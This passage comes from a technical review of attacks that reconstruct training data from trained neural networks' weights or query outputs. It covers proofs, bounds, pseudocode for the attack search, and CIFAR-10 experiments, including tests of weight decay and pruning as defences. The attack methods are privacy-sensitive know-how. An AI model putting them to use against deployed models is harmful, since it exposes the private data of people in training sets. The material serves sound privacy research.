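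The same calculation for a linear term gives the square root of c₁² + c₂², which is exactly 1. A purely linear activation therefore allows blends, as in the earlier counterexample with x₁ + x₂ and x₂ − x₁. For n inputs, Iurada and colleagues use the sums of neighbours from x₁ + x₂ up to xₙ₋₁ + xₙ, followed by xₙ − x₁, all rescaled to length √d. For even n, the feature vectors of these blends span the same subspace as those of the training inputs. For odd n, the last blend has to be xₙ + x₁, because the printed xₙ − x₁ makes the set linearly dependent. With three inputs, for example, x₃ − x₁ equals (x₂ + x₃) − (x₁ + x₂). If the training inputs are perpendicular, every blend lies 0.77√d from the nearest input, and adding parameters does not reduce that distance.

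### The sign of an input

So far the proof allows x̂ to be close to −xᵢ, a photographic negative. When x̂ is aligned with a single input xᵢ, the other cosines are close to zero and the equation reduces to

M ≈ bᵢ(μ₃²cᵢ³ + μ₄²cᵢ⁴ + …)

If cᵢ is close to −1, the odd-order terms are negative and the even-order terms are positive, so they partly cancel. Because |bᵢ| is at most about 1, the right-hand side then cannot reach M. This rules out cᵢ close to −1, but only if the activation has non-zero coefficients of both odd and even order at order 3 or above. If these coefficients are all of odd order, bᵢ = −1 restores the equality, and if they are all of even order, bᵢ = 1 does.

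If the activation is odd or even, the span does not determine the sign of an input x. Replacing x with −x either negates the whole feature vector or leaves it unchanged, so the span stays the same. With tanh, which is odd, an attacker who knew the span exactly could not tell a photograph from its negative without prior knowledge of what photographs look like.

ReLU is neither odd nor even, since ReLU(−z) = ReLU(z) − z. Replacing one input x with −x changes its feature vector by Vx, which in general takes it out of the original span. The exact span therefore still depends on the sign of x, but only through the linear part, which the proof discards. In practice, the attack on ReLU models returned −x instead of x for some inputs, until Iurada and colleagues switched to ReLU + tanh.

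### Theorem 2: missing inputs and duplicates

Theorem 1 alone allows all n candidates to lie close to the same training input, so with 100 photographs it guarantees the recovery of only one. An attacker can often conclude more from the distances between candidates. Two candidates close to the same training input are also close to each other, so if all n candidates are well separated, each must be close to a different training input and the attacker has recovered the whole set.

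The open question is whether a set of candidates containing near-duplicates can satisfy the span condition and still miss a training input. Iurada and colleagues proved that it cannot for n = 2. Under the same assumptions as Theorem 1, they proved that each of the two training inputs has a candidate close to it (Theorem 2).

Near-duplicates are harder to exclude than they look. The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 0.01) are almost equal, but they span the whole plane, because subtracting the first from the second and multiplying by 100 gives (0, 1). In the same way, two candidates x₁ + ε₁ and x₁ + ε₂, both close to x₁, have feature vectors that span a plane, and φ(Vx₂) might conceivably lie in it:

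φ(Vx₂) = b₁ φ(V(x₁ + ε₁)) + b₂ φ(V(x₁ + ε₂))

The proof assumes this equation and derives a contradiction. Let δ = ‖ε₂ − ε₁‖/√d measure how far apart the candidates are. Iurada and colleagues use μ₁ ≠ 0 to show that b₂ is at most of order 1/δ and that b₁ + b₂ stays bounded, so the two coefficients can be large only if they nearly cancel. The right-hand side is then approximately a multiple of φ(Vx₁) plus a derivative of the feature vector at x₁. The derivative in a direction u has entry φ′(v · x₁)(v · u) for each row v of V.

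If u = x₂, this derivative depends on x₂ only linearly. The feature vector φ(Vx₂) also has components of order 3 and above in v · x₂, and the derivative has almost no overlap with these. Taking the inner product of both sides with φ̃(Vx₂) gives about pM on the left and a quantity negligible compared with p on the right, so the two candidates cannot both be close to x₁.

With three training inputs, all three candidates may be close to one input, or two may be close to one input and the third close to another. The proof would have to treat these two kinds of repetition separately. Ignoring which input is which, there are 41 patterns of repetition for 10 candidates and 190,569,291 for 100. Larger clusters are also harder to handle because the first-order expansion used for a pair is no longer enough. Three nearby points can produce second differences, which behave like second derivatives, and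 four can produce third differences. Iurada and colleagues suspect that the central idea still works, because duplicates of one input should not be able to reproduce the high-order components of another, but they have not proved it.

### The proved condition and the observed threshold

The experiment on 100 photographs found a transition at about the same place as the theorems, but under quite different conditions.

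| | Theorems 1 and 2 | Experiment on 100 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker knows | The whole span of the training feature vectors | The weight vector θ* |
| Number of parameters | Growing faster than nd log² d | Error falls around dn; good copies at 10dn |
| Activation | Smooth, with conditions on its Hermite coefficients | ReLU |
| Outcome | Every candidate close to a training input; none missed if n = 2 | All 100 photographs recovered |

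The theorems describe a limit, so they give no number to check against a particular model, but taking their bounds literally gives an idea of how the parameter counts in the proof compare with those in practice. For these photographs d is 3,072, so log² d is about 64 and nd log² d is about 20 million, while the experiment recovered the photographs with 3 million parameters. At that size, √(dn/p) log d is about 2.5, but the proof requires it to be well below 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 2 billion parameters, even if the unspecified constant in front of it were 1.

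More parameters would not make the bound informative at this dimension, because its second term, d^(−0.1), does not depend on p. The proof bounds 1 − C² by a constant times √(dn/p) log d + d^(−0.1), and for CIFAR-10 photographs the second term is 0.45. It falls to 0.01 only when d reaches 10²⁰. The theorems therefore show that recovery becomes accurate as the dimension grows, but they do not explain why the experiments recover real photographs so much better than the bound guarantees.

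The theorems do not show that p ≫ dn is necessary, because they do not cover smaller models. Iurada and colleagues suspect, based on information capacity, that recovering a whole dataset is impossible when p is far below dn.

### One vector instead of a whole span

A more serious gap is that the attacker can't confirm a condition of Theorems 1 and 2 from the attack loss. The theorems require the candidates' feature vectors to span all n training feature vectors, but a loss of zero shows only that the candidates' span contains the published weights θ*, a single vector in the span of the training feature vectors.

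In three dimensions, suppose the training feature vectors are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and θ* is (1, 1, 0). Two candidates with feature vectors (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) have zero loss because the first equals θ*. Their span contains neither training feature vector, so the hypothesis of the theorems fails. In a random-feature model with p much larger than d, an attacker is very unlikely to find an input whose feature vector matches θ*, since the vector has p entries and the input only d. But the theorems do not rule out such a match, or less obvious combinations of n candidates.

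An attacker who knows the span can look for the training inputs one at a time. A feature vector lies in a given n-dimensional subspace when p − n equations hold, and an input of known length has d − 1 unknowns, so there are as many equations as unknowns when p is about n + d. For the 100 photographs this is about 3,200 parameters, compared with 307,200 for an attacker who has only θ* and must find all the photographs together. This count proves nothing by itself, as the linear activation shows. But it suggests that dn appears in the theorems because of error bounds that may be far from tight, and in the experiments because it is the number of unknowns when the attacker has only the weight vector.

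Iurada and colleagues tested whether their attack satisfies the stronger hypothesis anyway. After bringing the loss to zero, they measured how far the true training feature vectors lay from the span of the candidates' feature vectors. For models with p > n, the distance stayed large until p passed about dn and then dropped sharply. Above this threshold, matching one vector led the search to candidates whose feature vectors have a span that nearly contains the training feature vectors. This is good evidence about the candidates the search found, but there might be other zero-loss sets that it never reached. The theorems also require the span to contain the training feature vectors exactly, which a numerical search achieves only approximately.

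There is another reason to think that the weight vector alone can be enough. For a row v of V, the corresponding entry of θ* is

Σᵢ αᵢ φ(v · xᵢ)

This is also the output of a two-layer network on the input v. The network has n hidden neurons, its first-layer weights are the training inputs, and its output weights are the αᵢ. An attacker who holds V and θ* has p input-output examples from this network, so recovering the training data is the same problem as recovering a network's first-layer weights from examples. *Recovery Guarantees for One-hidden-layer Neural Networks* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2017) proves that an algorithm can recover these weights for certain activations that are smooth and homogeneous, meaning that scaling the input by a positive factor scales the output by a fixed power of that factor. When n < d, the required p is proportional to d times a polynomial in n and in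 a measure of how close the training inputs are to being linearly dependent. It grows only logarithmically with the desired precision.

The result supports the factor d but does not confirm a threshold at dn, because a polynomial in n may grow much faster than n. It also does not cover the usual activations, because ReLU is not smooth and tanh is not homogeneous.

Iurada and colleagues leave two problems open for random features with the activations in their theorems. One is to prove that every set of inputs with the lowest possible loss is the training set in some order. The other is to prove that gradient descent finds such a set, since the loss is not convex and the search could stop elsewhere. Tansley and colleagues have since proved a guarantee that starts from θ* itself and holds at finite width, under different assumptions.

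## Guarantees for the attack itself, at infinite and finite width

When an attacker who holds only θ* brings the attack loss to zero, the candidates give the same weighted sum as the training inputs:

Σᵢ αᵢ φ(Vxᵢ) = Σⱼ α̂ⱼ φ(Vx̂ⱼ)

where the hats mark the candidates and coefficients that the attacker found. The theorems of Iurada and colleagues need the whole span of the training feature vectors, not just this equation. Loo and colleagues proved for infinitely wide networks, and Tansley and colleagues for random-feature models of finite width, that the one equation can be enough. Both proofs use a kernel to measure the difference between the two sides.

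### From the attack loss to a distance between sets

A kernel is a function of two inputs that equals the inner product of their feature vectors. For a random-feature model it is

k_p(x, x′) = φ(Vx) · φ(Vx′) / p

Dividing by p is the same as dividing every feature vector by √p, and the coefficients αᵢ in this section refer to these scaled vectors. The kernel is then an average of p independent terms, one for each row of V. As p grows, it approaches a fixed function k_∞ that depends on the two inputs and the activation but not on V.

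Expanding the squared distance between the two sides of the equation gives

Σᵢⱼ αᵢαⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − 2 Σᵢⱼ αᵢα̂ⱼ k(xᵢ, x̂ⱼ) + Σᵢⱼ α̂ᵢα̂ⱼ k(x̂ᵢ, x̂ⱼ)

The square root of this expression is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two sets of points with positive or negative weights. The attack loss is therefore the squared MMD between the training inputs, weighted by αᵢ, and the candidates, weighted by α̂ⱼ.

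The MMD is zero when every feature has the same weighted sum over both sets. *On Reconstructing Training Data From Bayesian Posteriors and Trained Models* illustrates this with the features 1, x and x² of a single number x. Set A contains the points 1 and −1, each with weight 0.5, and set B contains 2 with weight 0.2 and −0.5 with weight 0.8.

| Feature | Weighted sum over A | Weighted sum over B |
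|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x | 0 | 0 |
| x² | 1 | 1 |
| x³ | 0 | 1.5 |

With the first three features, A and B are at distance zero although they share no points. The fourth feature separates them, and with all four, no two different pairs of points with non-zero weights are at distance zero. An infinitely wide model has infinitely many features, but they may still fail to distinguish some sets.

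### When zero distance means the same points

The model can represent only weighted sums of its features. A kernel is universal if these sums can approximate every continuous function on the sphere of inputs as closely as desired.

Suppose the MMD is zero for a universal kernel. Then every function g that the features can build satisfies

Σᵢ αᵢ g(xᵢ) = Σⱼ α̂ⱼ g(x̂ⱼ)

We can choose a g close to a narrow bump that has height 1 at x₁ and 0 at every other training input. The left side is then about α₁. The right side is about zero unless some candidate lies under the bump, so if α₁ is not zero, a candidate must lie there. This holds however narrow the bump is, so one of the candidates is x₁. The same argument with the two sets exchanged shows that every candidate with a non-zero total coefficient is a training input. More generally, Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and Lanckriet (2010) proved in *Universality,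 Characteristic Kernels and RKHS Embedding of Measures* that, on a sphere, the MMD separates all sets with signed weights exactly when the kernel is universal.

Many uses of the MMD need only a characteristic kernel, which *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* (2016) defines as one that separates any two probability distributions. This is too weak here because the coefficients can have either sign. For example, a single feature might equal 1 on a photograph and −1 on its negative. The feature's average under any probability distribution on the two images determines that distribution, so the kernel is characteristic on them. But a weight of 1 on the photograph alone gives the same weighted sum as a weight of −1 on the negative alone.

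A related problem with ReLU models without biases is that the negatives of the training inputs can fit the weights exactly as well as the originals. Since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, negating every input changes the weighted sum of feature vectors by V Σᵢ αᵢxᵢ. If Σᵢ αᵢxᵢ is zero, the sum doesn't change, at any width. This happens, for example, with three inputs of equal length at 120 degrees to each other and equal coefficients. It can't happen when the inputs are linearly independent, but the example shows that the kernel is not universal. Adding random biases inside the activation removes the symmetry.

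### The theorem for infinitely wide networks

In the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime, where the attacker matches Δθ, the kernel is the inner product of two gradients. As the width grows, it tends to a fixed function that stays the same throughout training.

Loo and colleagues assume training on the square loss with very small steps, inputs of length 1, a universal limiting kernel and non-zero coefficients. They also assume the attacker knows the initial weights. Under these conditions, they prove that if the attack loss tends to zero as the width grows, the candidates converge in probability to the training inputs. Training doesn't have to finish, because Δθ is a weighted sum of the same gradients throughout training, with only the coefficients changing.

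The last step of the proof uses continuity to conclude that candidates with near-zero loss are close to the true training data. This works if the attacker's coefficients stay bounded. Otherwise, the proof must also rule out near-duplicate candidates whose huge coefficients nearly cancel. The theorem also gives no width at which recovery becomes accurate.

*Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (Zhu, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof, written in Lean, of the training behaviour the attack relies on, for two-layer tanh networks with fixed biases. Above an explicit width, the squared training error falls exponentially with high probability. The only condition on the data is that a certain kernel matrix is not degenerate. The theorem does not cover reconstruction.

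### How far real networks are from the limit

Loo and colleagues tested the attack on fully connected networks with biases and widths from 256 to 4,096. Their paper calls these networks two-layer in some places and says they have two hidden layers in another. The networks learned to tell odd from even handwritten digits (MNIST) or animals from vehicles (CIFAR-10), using 20 to 500 training images. The attack searched for twice as many candidates as there were training images.

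The attack could reconstruct a certain number of images well from each network, and beyond that number quality dropped sharply. It recovered about 80 of the 200 digits used to train a network of width 1,024. The number of images recovered rose almost steadily with width.

Barzilai, Margalit and colleagues (2025) report results for this attack with 500 CIFAR-10 photographs in *Querying Kernel Methods Suffices for Reconstructing their Training Data*. They count a photograph as recovered if it and its reconstruction are each other's nearest match and their SSIM is above 0.4. The attack recovered 0.4% of the photographs at width 1,024 and 94.4% at width 4,096. Even the narrower network had about two first-layer weights for every unknown, so a shortage of equations doesn't explain the attack's failure at that width.

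Loo and colleagues tested whether the NTK approximation was the explanation. They trained a second set of networks in linearised form, replacing each network with its first-order approximation around the initial weights. This leaves the number of weights unchanged but makes the weighted-sum equation exact. The attack recovered more images from the linearised networks, and the reconstructions were better.

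For the ordinary networks, the researchers measured how much the kernel changed during training. Their measure, the kernel distance, was one minus the cosine of the angle between the matrices of kernel values on the training images before and after training. It reached about 0.03 on MNIST and 0.09 on CIFAR-10. The average reconstruction error rose with the kernel distance, and both were lower for wider networks and smaller training sets. Together with the results for the linearised networks, this is good evidence that departures from the NTK regime were a main cause of failure.

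Stopping training early usually helped the attack, even when the outputs still differed from labels of size 1 by about 0.45. Loo and colleagues suggest this is because the kernel has less time to change and the images contribute more equally to the weights early in training.

### Which images come out first

An image with a small coefficient contributes little to Δθ, and the attack can treat its contribution as noise. In the experiments, the correlation between coefficient size and reconstruction error ranged from −0.44 to −0.75. Images that the network is slow to fit have the largest coefficients and tend to be outliers.

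Removing the exposed images did not protect the others. Loo and colleagues started with 900 CIFAR-10 photographs and repeatedly deleted the 20 that were easiest to recover, training a new network on the rest each time. Photographs that had been safe became recoverable. The network's width shrank in proportion to √n, where n is the number of photographs, so the number of neurons per photograph rose from about 1.8 to 12. That might account for some of the effect, although the researchers chose this scaling because it had generally kept the attack about equally strong.

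When there are far fewer candidates than training images, this attack also mostly returns blends. Loo and colleagues computed 20 images from a network trained on 500 digits, then trained new networks on those images. The new networks distinguished odd from even digits with 88.5% accuracy, compared with 73.5% for networks trained on 20 random images and 92.9% for networks trained on all 500. A small set of images can therefore preserve much of what a network learned without reproducing its training images.

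### A guarantee at finite width

The theorem of Tansley and colleagues concerns random-feature models with biases, f(x) = φ(Vx + b) · θ/√p, where the entries of b are drawn from a standard Gaussian. The activation must be continuous, bounded and non-polynomial, with bounded slope; tanh is one example. The training inputs have length √d and lie at least Δ apart. Gradient descent starts from zero and reaches θ* exactly, and the attacker finds n candidates with an attack loss of exactly zero.

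Then with probability at least 1 − δ, every training input has a candidate within distance Δ, provided that

p ≥ 128 C²M⁴ (2d + 1)(S/c)⁴ · [ ln((4d + 2)/δ) + (2d/(2d + 1)) · ln(24CLM S²/(c²√d)) ]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| M, L | Upper bounds on the size of the activation and of its slope |
| c | A positive lower bound on the sizes of the true coefficients αᵢ |
| S | Sum of the sizes of all αᵢ and all α̂ᵢ |
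| C | Cost of building a bump of radius Δ from the features |

A side condition requires δ to be at most 16C(2d + 1)LM S²/(c²√d), which is normally far above 1 and so excludes nothing.

The proof makes the bump argument quantitative:

1. For a fixed pair of inputs, k_p is an average of p independent terms between −M² and M². Hoeffding's inequality therefore limits the probability that k_p differs from k_∞ by more than ε/2 to 2e^(−pε²/(8M⁴)). A net over the sphere extends this to an error of at most ε for all pairs at once, which requires p to be of order d/ε², up to logarithms.
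2. The attack loss is zero for k_p. Replacing k_p by k_∞ changes each kernel value by at most ε, so the squared MMD for k_∞ is at most εS².
3. For each training input xⱼ, take a bump with height 1 at xⱼ and height 0 beyond distance Δ. Universality supplies a function gⱼ that the features can build and that stays within c/(4S) of the bump. C is the largest squared norm of these functions, where the norm measures how large the weights on the features have to be.
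4. The weighted sums of gⱼ over the two sets differ by at most √C · √ε · S. Choosing ε = c²/(4CS²) makes this c/2, and replacing gⱼ by the bump itself adds at most c/4. If no candidate were within Δ of xⱼ, the two sums of the bump would differ by the size of αⱼ, which is at least c. This contradicts the bound of 3c/4.

The theorem rules out a missing training input for any n, which Iurada and colleagues could do only for n = 2.

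### How large the bound is

Suppose all the coefficients, true and recovered, have the same size. Then S/c = 2n, and the condition becomes

p ≥ 2,048 C²M⁴ (2d + 1) n⁴ · [logarithms]

This grows roughly like dn⁴. Equal true coefficients are the favourable case, because unequal ones make S larger relative to c. For 100 CIFAR-10 photographs, tanh and δ = 0.01, the right-hand side is about 3 × 10¹⁶ even with C = 1. C can hardly be smaller, because gⱼ must be nearly 1 at xⱼ and a function of norm √C cannot exceed M√C. The attack of Iurada and colleagues recovered such photographs from a ReLU model with 3 million parameters, about one ten-billionth of that number.

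The power of n comes from the worst case in step 2, where the errors in all the kernel values add up instead of partly cancelling. Covering this case requires ε to be of order 1/n², and p grows like 1/ε². The bound therefore proves that a finite width is enough, but it doesn't indicate the width at which recovery begins.

The constant C also grows with n, because the tolerance c/(4S) shrinks and gⱼ has to follow the bump more closely. C need not grow with d if Δ is a fixed fraction of √d, because the bump and k_∞ then depend only on the cosine between two inputs.

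The theorem uses Δ both as the separation between training inputs and as the accuracy of the recovered inputs. Perpendicular inputs are √(2d) apart, but a reconstruction with an error that large is no better than random noise. The theorem also holds for any smaller Δ, though this requires a narrower bump and a larger C. When Δ is at most half the true separation, no candidate can be close to two training inputs, so the n candidates match the n inputs one to one.

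### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem assumes bounded activations, which excludes ReLU. Tansley and colleagues use ReLU networks without biases in all their experiments, so the theorem does not cover the models they tested.

The bound depends on the recovered coefficients through S, so nobody can evaluate the condition before running the attack. At a given p, the condition also does not rule out false solutions with very large coefficients that nearly cancel.

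A single training input with a tiny coefficient makes c tiny and the bound enormous. But step 4 treats each input separately, so if c is a lower bound for only some of the coefficients, the same proof still guarantees recovery of the corresponding inputs. This agrees with Loo and colleagues' observation that images with large coefficients are the easiest to recover.

The requirement of an exact minimum can also be relaxed slightly. If the loss is η, the squared MMD in step 2 is at most εS² + η, and the contradiction in step 4 still holds as long as η is below 5c²/(16C). Even this loss is hard to reach, and the theorem doesn't show that gradient descent reaches it.

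### Data in a subspace

Tansley and colleagues proved that r can replace d in the bound if all the inputs lie in an r-dimensional subspace that the attacker knows. Write each input as x = Uz, where the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the subspace and z has r entries. Then Vx = (VU)z. Rotating a Gaussian vector doesn't change its distribution, so VU has r columns of independent Gaussian entries, and after rescaling this is an ordinary random-feature model with r-dimensional inputs. The net in step 1 therefore only has to cover a sphere in r dimensions.

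Any 100 photographs lie in a subspace of at most 100 dimensions, so r can be 100 instead of 3,072. This lowers the bound for the example to about 10¹⁵, still far beyond any practical model. The attacker also has to learn the subspace. A random-feature model does not reveal it directly because V never changes, but the change in a two-layer network's first layer does, and Tansley and colleagues use this in their practical attack.

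### Recovery from queries alone

If a random-feature model's V is public, an attacker who can only submit inputs may not need the published weights, because the output is linear in θ and p queries with linearly independent feature vectors determine θ exactly. This doesn't work for kernel models with infinitely many features, which compute their output as f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ) without writing down a weight vector. Barzilai and colleagues showed that queries can expose the training data of these models too.

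The attacker knows the kernel k, submits q inputs z₁, …, z_q and records the numerical outputs. The attacker then adjusts candidate training inputs x̂ᵢ and coefficients α̂ᵢ until Σᵢ α̂ᵢ k(zⱼ, x̂ᵢ) matches the recorded output for every zⱼ.

If the attacker uses n̂ ≥ n candidates and more than n̂(d + 2) random queries, then with probability 1 every exact solution contains all the training inputs. Any surplus candidates are duplicates or have a coefficient of zero. The queries can come from any distribution with a density. The proof requires the training inputs to be distinct with non-zero coefficients, and the kernel to be strictly positive definite and given by power series except at isolated points.

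The proof first counts dimensions. A set of n̂ weighted points has n̂(d + 1) degrees of freedom, and each random query removes one from the sets that give a wrong function. With more queries than degrees of freedom, the probability that any wrong function matches all the outputs is zero. The additional n̂ queries deal with the isolated points where the power series fails.

The last step is to show that equal functions have equal training sets. The difference between the two functions is a weighted sum of kernels centred on at most n + n̂ distinct points, and it is zero at each of those points. This gives a linear system whose matrix contains the kernel values between the points. Strict positive definiteness makes this matrix invertible, so all the weights in the difference are zero. The same reasoning applies to the infinite-width attack, so an exact match between finite sets doesn't require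 universality.

In the main experiments, Barzilai and colleagues attacked models trained by kernel regression on 500 CIFAR-10 photographs. They used 500,000 queries, which needed no labels and were mostly synthetic images resembling the training data. The theorem requires about 1.54 million queries, but each query returned ten outputs, one per class, and counting all ten suggests that about 154,000 queries might be enough.

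| Kernel | Photographs recovered with 500 candidates |
|---|---|
| Laplace, e^(−γ‖x − x′‖) | 77.0% |
| Gaussian, e^(−γ‖x − x′‖²) | 62.2% |
| Cubic polynomial | 24.2% |
| NTK | 4.6% |

With 700 candidates, the rate for the Laplace kernel rose to 96.6%. For the Gaussian kernel, the query attack outperformed the weight-based attack of Loo and colleagues, which recovered 42.8% when Barzilai and colleagues ran it on an approximation with 400,000 random features. The uniqueness theorem also covers the NTK, yet the rate for that kernel was low, so uniqueness does little to guarantee that the search will succeed.

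The dimension count may also apply to random features, because the p entries of θ* resemble the answers to p random queries. For an activation such as tanh, this suggests that exact equality identifies the training inputs once p exceeds about n(d + 1), close to the threshold in the experiments and far below dn⁴. The proof would need adapting, because a random-feature model's coefficients αᵢ depend on V, while Barzilai and colleagues fix the attacked function before they draw the queries. A dimension count also does not bound the reconstruction error when the loss is small but not zero, as it always is at the end of a real attack.

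## What the attack recovers from random-feature and two-layer models in experiments

How close the candidates come to the training inputs when the loss is small but not zero is a question for experiments, and Iurada and colleagues ran the most systematic ones. For a random-feature model, their search works as follows, where X̂ holds the n candidates, U is their latest move and η is the step size:

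```
X̂ ← n random Gaussian inputs;  U ← 0
repeat
    Φ̂ ← feature vectors of the candidates
    solve (Φ̂Φ̂ᵀ) α̂ = Φ̂θ*          (n equations for the best coefficients)
    L ← ‖θ*‖² − θ*ᵀΦ̂ᵀα̂             (the attack loss)
    U ← 0.9 U − η · (gradient of L with respect to X̂)
    X̂ ← X̂ + U
    rescale every candidate to length √d
until L < 10⁻⁷ ‖θ*‖²
```

The momentum factor of 0.9 means that each move repeats nine-tenths of the previous one and adds a new step downhill, which carries the search across stretches where the loss is nearly flat. When the search stops, the part of θ* that the candidates do not account for is about 1/3,000 as long as θ*. The researchers use the true inputs only after the search, to match them with the candidates and compute the reconstruction error.

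### Random-feature models

All the models in this table use ReLU.

| Training data | Loss | n | d | dn | Random seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random points on a sphere | Square | 20 | 30 | 600 | 10 |
| Random points on a sphere | Square | 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 10 |
| Random points on a sphere | Square | 100 | 30 | 3,000 | 10 |
| Random points on a sphere | Square | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10 |
| Random points on a sphere | Logistic | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10 |
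| CIFAR-10 photographs | Square | 100 | 3,072 | 307,200 | 4 |
| Tiny-ImageNet photographs | Square | 20 | 12,288 | 245,760 | Several |

With the square loss, the training error reached zero once p passed n, but the reconstruction error fell towards zero only once p passed dn. The sphere experiments varied n and d separately, and the value of p at which the reconstruction error dropped changed with their product, which is good evidence that the threshold doesn't depend on n or d alone. However, four small cases can hardly distinguish dn from dn log d, because log d is 3.4 for one of the two values of d and 4.6 for the other.

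The labels for the sphere experiments were a linear function of the input plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. For CIFAR-10, the researchers used the first 50 frogs and the first 50 trucks, and the results hardly varied between seeds. At p = 10dn, where the copies were accurate, the fixed matrix V has 9.4 billion entries, about 31,000 for every number in the training data. The attacker needs all of these entries or the seed that generated them. The reconstructions of 20 Tiny-ImageNet photographs, each 64 × 64 pixels, also looked like the originals at p = 10dn.

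Before training, the researchers standardised the photographs using statistics of the selected images. An attacker would also need those statistics to restore the original colours.

The logistic loss gave the usual threshold near dn, even though only margin points enter the limiting equations of a classifier trained with this loss. Each training step adds to θ a non-zero multiple of every feature vector, always with the same sign as that point's label. After the million steps that Iurada and colleagues used, every point therefore still had a non-zero coefficient, and θ was exactly a weighted sum of all 100 feature vectors.

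### Zero loss with the wrong photographs

For the 100 CIFAR-10 photographs, the attack's loss fell to its stopping value even when p was between n and dn and the recovered images were wrong. The optimiser did not cause these errors, because a search that got stuck would have ended with a loss well above zero.

This happens because there are 153,600 more unknowns than equations at p = dn/2. The candidates can therefore usually move in that many independent directions without changing the loss. The attacker would need prior knowledge to rule out the wrong solutions, since a better optimiser or more computing time would not help.

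The attack can also fail because its search does not converge. Iurada and colleagues ran the attack with five step sizes and ten seeds on models trained on 20 CIFAR-10 photographs. With step sizes of 500, 1,000 or 2,000, the loss converged within 60,000 iterations, and the reconstruction error dropped to zero for p well above dn. With step sizes of 4,000 or 8,000, the loss oscillated and did not converge within 60,000 iterations.

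The search stops at a small positive loss, so strictly speaking, these experiments show only approximate solutions. But above dn, the same tolerance was small enough for the search to recover the training data.

### Two-layer networks with both layers trained

Iurada and colleagues next trained both layers of ReLU networks with ten outputs, one for each CIFAR-10 class. They used the square loss and a million steps of gradient descent on the whole training set.

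The attack takes its equations only from the last layer's weights. It replaces θ* with the change in the output weights and computes feature vectors with the final first-layer matrix W. Each of the ten outputs has its own m weights, whose change is approximately a weighted sum of the n training feature vectors, so the attack has p_L = 10m equations.

With ten photographs, dn is 30,720, and the reconstruction error began to fall once p_L passed this value, at a width of 3,072. This agrees with the random-feature result, but two things weaken the evidence. With ten outputs and ten photographs, the conditions p_L > dn and m > d are the same, so the experiment cannot distinguish between them. The attacker also has ten weighted sums of ten feature vectors, which are normally enough to determine their span, and the theorems of Iurada and colleagues assume this extra information.

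The researchers also recovered 100 photographs, ten from each class, that look the same as the originals. For this they used p_L = 4dn, which implies a very large network:

| Quantity | Calculation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers in the training data | 100 × 3,072 | 307,200 |
| Output weights, p_L | 4 × 307,200 | 1,228,800 |
| Width, m | 1,228,800 / 10 | 122,880 |
| First-layer weights | 122,880 × 3,072 | 377,487,360 |
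| **All trained weights** | | **378,716,160** |

This is 3.8 million trained weights per photograph. At that ratio, a network trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images would have about 189 billion weights. Such a wide network should be close to the NTK regime, so its last layer should behave much like a random-feature model.

The threshold in p_L is specific to this attack, because the attack leaves most of the network's weights out of its equations. If the equations included all the weights, a two-layer network with ten outputs would have more equations than unknowns for ten photographs at a width of only 10. Buzaglo and colleagues recovered ten photographs from networks only slightly wider than that, although their networks had two hidden layers and used a different loss.

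The last-layer attack also works on residual networks (ResNets), which combine convolutions with shortcut connections between layers. Iurada and colleagues trained ResNets with a single output on ten images of frogs and trucks, and the error again fell once p_L exceeded dn. With one output, this threshold can't be confused with m > d. At the threshold, the networks have about 30 million weights in total.

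### Changing the conditions

When Iurada and colleagues repeated the attack on the 100 photographs with a different random seed, the sign errors that ReLU allows appeared, and using ReLU + tanh removed all of them. An attacker can usually recognise a photographic negative and invert it, but might find it harder to guess the sign of a list of medical measurements.

When the attack searches for too few images, it recovers blends. For a model trained on 50 photographs, these blends became clearer as the number of candidates rose from 5 to 10 and 20. A blend can lower the loss more than an exact copy of one photograph because it accounts for part of several photographs' contributions.

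Weight decay gave no protection. Iurada and colleagues trained random-feature models on sphere data with a penalty c‖θ‖² added to the mean squared error, for c from 0.1 to 100, and the threshold for recovery stayed about the same. They point out that the effect of a fixed penalty becomes negligible as p grows. There is also a simpler reason, which applies at any p. The trained weights are

θ = Φᵀ(ΦΦᵀ + ncI)⁻¹y

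where I is the identity matrix. This is still a weighted sum of the training feature vectors. The penalty changes only the coefficients, and the attack solves for those anyway.

Pruning, which deletes some of the trained weights to make a model smaller, makes recovery harder. The researchers used Optimal Brain Surgeon, a method that chooses which weights to delete so that the training error rises as little as possible, and adjusts the rest to compensate. When they kept 80%, 50% or 20% of the weights, recovery required a larger original model. If each remaining weight supplies one equation, a model that keeps 20% of its weights would need about 5dn weights before pruning.

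The last-layer attack gave similar results for two-layer networks trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers with several classes. With p_L = 4dn, it also recovered five photographs from a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. With five outputs and a standard output layer, this means the network represents each image with 12,288 numbers, compared with 768 in the common ViT-B/16 model.

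### Finding the data's subspace in the first layer

The last-layer attack uses W only to compute feature vectors. Tansley and colleagues also use the change in W, ΔW = W − W₀, to narrow the search. Training changes each row of W by a weighted sum of the training inputs, so if the inputs lie in an r-dimensional subspace, the rows of ΔW do too. For example, if the training inputs are (1, 2, 0) and (3, −1, 0), every row of ΔW ends in zero, so an attacker can search over only the first two coordinates.

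A subspace may point in any direction, so the general method has three steps:

1. Compute the singular value decomposition of ΔW. This gives a list of perpendicular directions in input space, each with a singular value that measures how much the rows of ΔW vary along it.
2. Keep the r directions with the largest singular values as the columns of a matrix Û.
3. Run the projection attack on the last layer with candidates of the form x̂ = Ûz, adjusting the r numbers in z instead of the d numbers in x̂.

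The experiment used 100 random points from a 30-dimensional subspace of a 60-dimensional space, and two-layer ReLU networks with one output and no biases. At width 1,000, the singular values dropped sharply after the thirtieth, so an attacker could have estimated the subspace's dimension, r, from them.

The subspace attack performed as well as a version that used the true subspace, and it needed a model about half as wide as the ordinary attack did. Counting the unknowns predicts this ratio, because the subspace reduces them from 100 × 60 = 6,000 to 100 × 30 = 3,000. But each search ran for a fixed 10,000 steps, whereas Iurada and colleagues waited for the loss to converge, so some of the advantage may come from a faster search.

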